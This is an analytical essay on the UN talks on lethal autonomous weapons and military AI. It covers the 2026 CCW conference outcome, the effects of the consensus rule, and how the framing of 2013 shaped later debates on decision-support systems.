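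The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiating a legally binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty during the week. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

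Diplomats told reporters that Russian objections over procedural rules forced the cancellation of several formal meetings (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). The members never formally reviewed the convention and its protocols, the task that gives the conference its name. Much of the bargaining took place in private, and Stop Killer Robots complained that civil society groups and observers could not attend many of the discussions.

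The delegates finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Thöni said afterwards that some had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The delegates agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the convention.

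The weak mandate of 2021 also used the word "elaborate", but the group's task has slowly advanced since then. In 2021 the group had to elaborate possible measures, in 2023 it had to formulate elements of an instrument, and now it has to produce the instrument itself. According to Anews's summary, the new mandate also describes the instrument as dealing with the "application and implementation" of humanitarian law. Russia and the United States can read this as confirming that existing law is sufficient and needs only explanation. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would be harder to fit in because it would add to the law, though the mandate leaves room for "other possible measures".

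Nakamitsu called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that Guterres had wanted states to negotiate and conclude one by the end of 2026, Anews reported. CNA describes his deadline as the date for starting negotiations, and the conference missed that too. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

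### The consensus rule and the interests behind it

Without the consensus rule, the conference would probably have voted to negotiate. A two-thirds majority, which Rosert had proposed for the CCW, would require 86 votes if all 128 members took part. More than 95 countries supported a treaty, which would have been enough if nearly all of them were members and voted in line with their statements.

The consensus rule also affected the text. Austria, Belgium and Brazil had to drop the paragraph on manufacture and transfer, because a few delegations could otherwise have rejected the whole report in the last hours of a three-year mandate. Under majority voting, the three countries could have tried to keep the paragraph. Bargaining under consensus favours governments that are content with no agreement, since they lose little if the talks fail.

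But a vote to negotiate would not have made Russia or the United States accept the result. Both could stay out of a new protocol, and both have resisted binding rules in more than one setting. Russia voted against the Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024, when its vote could not block anything. The United States supported those two resolutions but had opposed a treaty in the CCW in 2021, and it still opposed one in 2026 under a different administration. The United States objected to binding rules before its current distrust of UN processes began, and it would probably object to them in any forum.

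With 163 votes, supporters of a treaty could start negotiations through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or negotiate outside the UN, as governments did over landmines and cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had advised them to consider other procedural options if the conference failed to agree on a negotiating mandate. So far they have preferred to keep talking to the countries that build the weapons. Many of them evidently think that a treaty without those countries would achieve too little, or do not want a quarrel with a powerful ally.

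A treaty on autonomous weapons may be more useful than its skeptics think. The United States and Russia never joined the ban on landmines, yet it greatly reduced the trade in mines and made their use harder to justify publicly. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly stop its members from making or exporting machines that find and attack people on their own, which would matter in wars between smaller states. It would do less to restrain the largest armies. It would probably also achieve less than the landmine treaty did, because autonomous weapons are likely to be far more useful to armies than mines were.

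Negotiations have not begun, and the agreed text is weak, because of the consensus rule. Even a successful negotiation might not bind the major military powers, because of their own interests. But consensus has led Russia and the United States to accept a definition covering weapons they already own, which a vote could not have done. In 2028 the expert group will need their agreement again to recommend a binding protocol. Both countries will have more reason to compromise if the other governments are by then ready to negotiate elsewhere.

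## Evidence that the early framing influenced later debates

The early framing obviously influenced the expert group that will work on autonomous weapons until 2028. Its subject is still the one CCW members chose in November 2013, "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Most other similarities between early and later documents are harder to interpret. Participants in the 2019 New York workshop worried about hidden errors, haste and excessive trust in machines. Many of the states that wrote to Guterres in 2025 had the same worries, but they could have learned about all three risks from their own armed forces.

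Citations, distinctive wording, recurring people and donors, and procedural decisions can each help distinguish borrowing from coincidence. Together they suggest that the CCW talks strongly affected the later debate about military AI. There is much less evidence that the Advisory Board or the workshop did.

### What later authors cite

Unal and Richard both worked at UNODA, which had co-hosted the workshop and published its proceedings, so their 2024 paper is a good place to look for traces of the workshop. None of the paper's more than 120 footnotes refers to the workshop or to the Advisory Board's reports.

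The *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that Unal and Richard cite is a 2020 report by RAND, an American research organisation, not Paul Scharre's workshop paper of the same title. They do cite Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* when they distinguish automatic, automated and autonomous machines. The workshop had discussed accidental escalation, data poisoning and automation bias, but Unal and Richard's sources on these topics are academic and American government publications from 2019 or later.

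Their oldest source on autonomous weapons is *Losing Humanity*, the 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. They also quote the CCW's guiding principle that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". They therefore used the early work of both campaigners and negotiators.

UNIDIR's 2025 study cites no research older than 2020, so it omits the institute's own eight papers on autonomy, the Board and the workshop. The Stimson Center, which co-hosted the workshop, appears in the study's notes only as the publisher of an unrelated brief on the arms trade. The study does refer to the CCW's guiding principles, as Unal and Richard do, and recommends them as one possible starting point for principles on military AI.

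Guterres mentions neither the Board nor the workshop in his own part of the 2025 report to the General Assembly. The omission is weak evidence against their influence, because his task was to summarise what states had written and nearly all his references are to UN resolutions.

The omissions from the history on UNODA's web page about military AI are harder to excuse. As the page stood in September 2025, the office wrote that the General Assembly first considered the subject in 2024 and that earlier discussions took place in groups "outside the UN". It left out its own workshop and a meeting, described by Unal and Richard, that Germany held on military AI on 3 August 2023 as president of the Conference on Disarmament. Guterres was more careful and wrote that states had "largely" discussed the subject outside UN forums.

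If UNODA's own staff left the workshop out of both a long paper and a short history, it was probably not an important reference point for them. The missing citations don't prove that the workshop had no influence, because officials pick up many ideas in conversation and never record where they came from.

One chain of citations leads back to the early period. Unal and Richard take their description of AI from the Secretary-General's 2023 report on science and technology, and UNODA uses almost the same words on its web page. That report belongs to the annual series that the Assembly first requested in 2017. The series has had a modest but well-documented influence by giving officials a standard description of AI to copy.

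### What the shared words reveal

Declarations such as the summit texts seldom have footnotes, so their wording is a better test of influence than their citations. The table lists the earliest use traced for six terms in the main diplomatic documents and related work. Earlier uses may well exist, and engineers and soldiers had used some of the terms long before diplomats did.

| Term | Earliest use traced | Later use | Likely route |
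|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | CCW mandate, November 2013, after "lethal autonomous robotics" in Heyns's report that May | First resolution on military AI, 2024, as the subject to set aside | Directly from the CCW |
| Human control | Robotics critics in Berlin, 2010 | States' views on military AI, 2025 | From campaigners and the CCW talks |
| Militarisation | Title of the New York workshop, 2019 | None in Unal and Richard, Guterres's own 2025 text or UNIDIR's 2025 study | Abandoned |
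| Military domain | The Hague summit, February 2023 | Conference on Disarmament, August 2023; General Assembly, 2024 | From outside the UN |
| Responsible | "Responsible innovation" in Guterres's 2018 agenda; NATO's principles of responsible use, 2021 | The Hague summit and the American declaration, 2023; General Assembly, 2024 | Mainly from outside the UN |
| Decision support | The idea in the UN study of 1990; the phrase in Unal and Richard, 2024 | SIPRI and others, 2025 | An old idea under a newer name |

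A long, slightly awkward phrase that recurs is better evidence of influence than a short term such as "human control", which two people can easily think of independently. One of the CCW's guiding principles calls for accountability through the operation of weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". In 2025 Guterres reported that states wanted human accountability for military AI, including "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The states were supposed to be concentrating on subjects other than autonomous weapons, but they, or the officials who summarised their replies, used the CCW's exact words, which they are very unlikely to have come up with independently.

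The earlier disagreement about "meaningful human control" also continued in the later debates, so early choices can leave later participants with an unresolved dispute as well as an agreed phrase.

By contrast, governments did not keep the word "militarisation" from the workshop's title when they took up the same broad subject four years later, in 2023. They preferred "responsible" and "the military domain", which suggest more acceptance of military AI.

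UNIDIR credits the summits and the American declaration with moving the debate beyond autonomous weapons. The General Assembly adopted its resolution less than two years after the first summit, and the Netherlands and South Korea led both efforts, which supports this claim. But the two governments also helped fund the programme that produced UNIDIR's study, so UNIDIR had some reason to overstate the summits' influence.

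### The same people and donors

Funding is a stronger link between the early and late periods than citations are. The Netherlands and Switzerland paid for UNIDIR's first papers on autonomy. Switzerland later funded the New York workshop, while the Netherlands organised the first summit and then, with South Korea, sponsored the first resolution on military AI. The Netherlands, Switzerland and South Korea all supported UNIDIR's technology programme in 2025, as did Czechia, Germany, Italy, Norway and Microsoft.

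The Netherlands stands out among these donors because it supported the early research on weapons and then led the effort to discuss other military uses of AI. The research may have led to the diplomacy, but the Dutch foreign ministry may instead have funded a paper in 2014 and a summit in 2023 out of the same worry about military AI, and it might have held the summit without the paper. Settling this would take evidence from inside the ministry, such as a memorandum in which an official used UNIDIR's work to argue for the summit.

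Some of the same people also appear throughout. Izumi Nakamitsu wrote the foreword to UNODA's 2017 volume on autonomous weapons and still headed the office when the CCW conference ended in November 2026. Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09 before he addressed CCW delegates in 2014. He also wrote for the workshop in 2019, and Unal and Richard took their account of autonomy from him.

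Unal and Richard thank several such people for contributing to the 2023 conference in Geneva. They include Kerstin Vignard, a senior official at UNIDIR while it was publishing its papers on autonomy, and Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI. Boulanin later wrote UNODA's handbook for AI engineers with Charles Ovink, a UNODA official who had helped review Unal and Richard's paper. Later officials could have absorbed early ideas from people like these without reading the early documents.

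It is plausible that recurring experts carried the early framing into later debates, but this is difficult to test. Few people specialise in military AI and disarmament, so the same names would recur even if earlier meetings had no influence on later ones. Experts also change their minds, so Scharre's presence in 2014 and 2024 does not mean that he was repeating his 2014 views in 2024.

### Decisions that later diplomats had to work around

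The strongest evidence of influence is procedural. In 2024, the General Assembly asked for views on military AI, with a focus on areas "other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". The sponsors would have had no reason to specify this focus if the CCW had not already been discussing such weapons for a decade.

World leaders had confirmed the arrangement only three months earlier, at a UN summit in New York. In the Pact for the Future, they promised to "advance with urgency" the discussions on lethal autonomous weapons in the CCW's expert group (Nadibaidze, 2024, *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*). The group had by then met for seven years without agreeing on a definition, but governments wanted it to work faster and did not propose to replace it.

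The word "lethal" may have had a wider effect too. In its 2025 reply to Guterres, Argentina asked for a clear distinction between lethal and non-lethal uses of military AI. It described AI, particularly in non-lethal uses, as a legitimate and valuable tool, and listed support for intelligence processing among its priorities. But a program that processes intelligence to produce a list of targets is hard to classify as either lethal or non-lethal. "Lethal" is a common word, so Argentina may have drawn its distinction independently of the CCW, but the distinction raises the same difficulty that CCW delegates had been arguing about since 2018.

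The 2013 wording does not, however, explain everything the CCW left out. SIPRI notes an argument that the phrase "emerging technologies in the area of" autonomous weapons already allows the expert group to consider decision-support systems. If that reading is correct, members could have discussed these systems without a new mandate but chose to give them little attention.

Members also went beyond some of the limits that the early wording seemed to impose. The definition they accepted in 2026, after more than twelve years, is not limited to "emerging" or "lethal" weapons.

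The choice of forum has been much harder to change than the wording. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer considers the CCW an especially difficult place to write a binding duty to keep meaningful human control, although he thinks it feasible. Changing the wording required only the agreement of the delegates present, whereas leaving the CCW would probably mean losing the main military powers.

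None of this procedural influence clearly belongs to the Advisory Board, which endorsed a forum that governments were already discussing.

### Campaigners and AI researchers

The strongest rival explanation for the events of 2013 is the campaign against killer robots. Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and five other organisations founded it in October 2012, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020). The Board made its recommendations eight months later. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, report "near unanimity among governments" that civil society put autonomous weapons on the UN's arms control agenda.

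Sauer is a member of the robot arms control committee, so he has some interest in crediting the campaign. But he and Rosert attribute the belief to governments, which have less reason to flatter activists, and their article mainly criticises the campaign's strategy.

Chesterman's much later history, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), gives a similar account. He traces global efforts to regulate military AI from the founding of the committee in 2009, through civil society, to Christof Heyns's 2013 report and the CCW, and does not mention the Board. Belfield gives AI researchers more of the credit, and thinks they played key roles both when arms control organisations adopted the issue and when the UN process began. The two accounts are compatible, since the campaign included many researchers.

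The campaign also helps explain how people understood the problem. According to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, Human Rights Watch "honed" the killer-robot frame with its 2012 report. Until then, people had confused autonomous weapons with drones, and their objections ranged from robots' inability to distinguish targets to the fear that robots would make war more likely. Human Rights Watch separated the weapons from drones and focused mainly on the legal objection. The Board made much the same separation the following June, and the legal objection was well suited to the CCW's approach, which was also legal. The CCW paid less attention to the fear of more frequent wars, though that fear was prominent again at the 2019 workshop.

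The reasons campaigners chose this subject are less clear. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* and other scholarship describe Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross as "gatekeepers", organisations whose support largely determines which disarmament causes succeed. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found that other groups tend to join a cause once these two commit to it, and that causes the two neglect tend to fade.

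*‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) argues that this gives the large organisations too much credit. It points out that killer robots looked like a poor choice of subject because the weapons had no known victims, no government was sponsoring the campaign, and activists were already busy with nuclear weapons and with explosives in towns. It attributes the campaign to a small group of professionals who moved from one weapons campaign to the next. They already had the contacts and legal expertise they needed, and they were competing to be first with a new issue.

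They also consider the subject too complex for a simple, catchy message. That seems wrong, because their own paper opens with a robot handing out "ban killer robots" stickers near Parliament in London. But their account of professional habit would explain why the campaign asked for a ban treaty based on humanitarian law, as the earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had. If they are right, some of the framing that later diplomats inherited from 2013 came from those earlier campaigns.

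### American policy and the Red Cross

The United States had its own vocabulary from the beginning, and the 2025 CCW draft looks like a compromise between that vocabulary and the campaigners'. The United States influenced the wider debate more directly by launching its declaration on responsible military use at the first summit.

The Red Cross influenced the discussion mostly through definitions and legal analysis. Its definition of autonomous weapons is very similar to the one that CCW members later accepted, but so is the Pentagon's 2012 definition. The wording alone is not enough to tell whether the final text came from either of these or whether delegates chose the obvious words for what they were describing.

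UNIDIR's contribution is also difficult to separate from the American and Red Cross contributions. The 2025 draft's limits on time, area and targets are consistent with UNIDIR's 2014 advice, but Article 36, the Red Cross and several governments had recommended similar limits. UNIDIR probably helped delegates understand the options, but there is no sign that they would have overlooked these limits without its work.

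### War and general-purpose AI

The spread of military AI itself could explain much of the later debate. In a *Q&A* on decision-support systems by Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, a researcher says the debate has broadened from killer robots to how people and AI work together, and gives the increased evidence from Ukraine as one reason. SIPRI says people calling for wider talks cite Israel's reported use of AI to inform targeting decisions as an example.

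The dates help separate these causes. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a year before the first summit. The war in Gaza began in October 2023, eight months after the summit, so it cannot explain why governments began discussing military AI broadly. It probably helps explain why decision-support systems became so prominent afterwards. In his 2025 report, Guterres cited concerns about reported uses of AI in current conflicts, including its role in fighting in densely populated areas.

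Chesterman observes that many governments have quietly accepted Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. So although the war gave supporters of regulation better evidence, it also gave some of their allies a reason to hesitate.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, less than three months before the summit. Governments need longer than that to plan an international conference, so ChatGPT was probably not the original reason for holding the summit, but it did bring the process more attention. Chesterman dates public and political interest in advanced AI to ChatGPT's release, and Unal and Richard begin their paper with recent progress in AI, including the move from narrow systems to models that can do many tasks.

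General-purpose models have since weakened the old divisions between subjects. Chesterman describes separate communities of experts working on civilian AI, military AI and the dangers of very advanced AI. He sees the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic as a sign that these communities may become harder to keep apart, because it concerned one commercial model that might be used for both killing and surveillance. No framing from 2013 could have caused that problem, and none of the forums created since is well suited to it.

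### Did killer robots hide decision-support systems?

Several scholars think the early focus on autonomous weapons did harm. Bode and Huelss argue that the science-fiction image of such weapons makes them look like a future problem that perhaps will never arrive, so it is easy to overlook how autonomous features already in use are gradually changing military practice. Liu (2024), in *Military AI Governance*, complains that decision-support systems have received less attention even though armies are likely to use them more widely. SIPRI (2025) took up the resulting question of how these systems fit into the existing international talks.

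Unal and Richard divide military tasks into "downstream" ones, such as selecting and attacking a target, and "upstream" ones, such as analysing the surroundings or estimating civilian harm. The downstream tasks depend on the upstream ones, but in their view experts have not paid enough attention to this dependence.

Suppose a program estimates how many civilians are in an office building, using data collected only on weekdays during the war's first month. Since then, 60 families have moved in to shelter there at night. The program estimates that the building is empty after dark, so a commander orders a strike at midnight to spare civilians. Even a fully effective treaty on autonomous weapons might not affect this attack, because the commander has full control of the missile.

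The early framing did not completely hide the problem. UNIDIR had raised it in 2014, and participants in the 2019 workshop spent much of their time on it. Outside the UN, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 against their company's work on Project Maven, which Belfield gives as the leading example of organised protest in the technology industry. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Experts and many engineers had noticed the problem, but diplomats had no regular meeting at which to deal with it.

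Defenders of the narrow focus can reply that it made the talks possible. The best evidence comes from the CCW, where governments argued over even the narrow mandate of 2013. Because the CCW decides by consensus, a mandate that also covered all targeting software would surely have been harder to agree on. UNIDIR's 2025 study likewise accepts that particular uses of AI need specialist discussions and warns about "scope creep", the tendency of talks to take in more and more subjects. It also recommends a broad UN process, partly so that the specialists can stay focused.

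The history of blinding lasers gives this reply some support. In the 1970s diplomats discussed lasers as one of several "future weapons", and lasers seemed less urgent than napalm, which had already injured many people. According to Rosert and Sauer, the issue made progress once governments and the Red Cross treated it separately. But by then the technology had also advanced and armies had used some versions in battle, so it is unclear how much narrowing the subject helped. Lasers are also easier to separate from other weapons than an attack is from the software that prepares it.

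A narrow mandate was probably necessary for talks in the CCW but not for all talks. The 2013 mandate did not prevent states from discussing decision support elsewhere, and in 2024 the General Assembly adopted a much broader resolution by a large majority. Its adoption shows that states could have begun exchanging views earlier if a government had proposed it, but not that they could have negotiated rules on the whole subject, because the resolution required little of them. By the time states met in June 2026, American forces had used Maven in Iran. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) also lists Lavender, an Israeli command and targeting system, as already deployed.

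A different early argument might have extended to this software more easily. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer share UNIDIR's concern that the legal objection disappears once the weapons can tell civilians from combatants, and they would put human dignity first. Their 2020 article proposes a positive duty to keep humans in control instead of a ban on a type of machine. Unlike a ban on machines that attack by themselves, such a duty could cover the officer who approves a computer's list of targets, because it concerns what the human does.

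Dignity has its own weakness as a basis for rules, because governments disagree about what it requires. The demand for human control also spread quickly without appeals to dignity. By 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was calling "meaningful human control" the positive framing of its goal. Diplomats therefore already had the idea that Rosert and Sauer recommend, and used it mostly to discuss weapons.

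Simmons-Edler and colleagues would start from how a system behaves. They object that strict definitions of autonomous weapons exclude most systems now in use, citing one that requires a weapon to expand its abilities beyond human expectations. They propose instead closer oversight of any military system that meets two conditions. It must depend on modern AI methods that create particular risks, such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings, and it must help to choose targets, use force or advise on lethal force with some degree of autonomy.

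A program that ranks vehicles for an artillery officer would meet both conditions. The radar-hunting Harpy would probably meet only the second, since it follows fairly simple and predictable rules. By contrast, the CCW's definition covers the Harpy but not the officer's software. Neither approach would cover everything that worries people about machines in war, and using both would require governments to decide when a computer's output is advice about killing and when it is only information.
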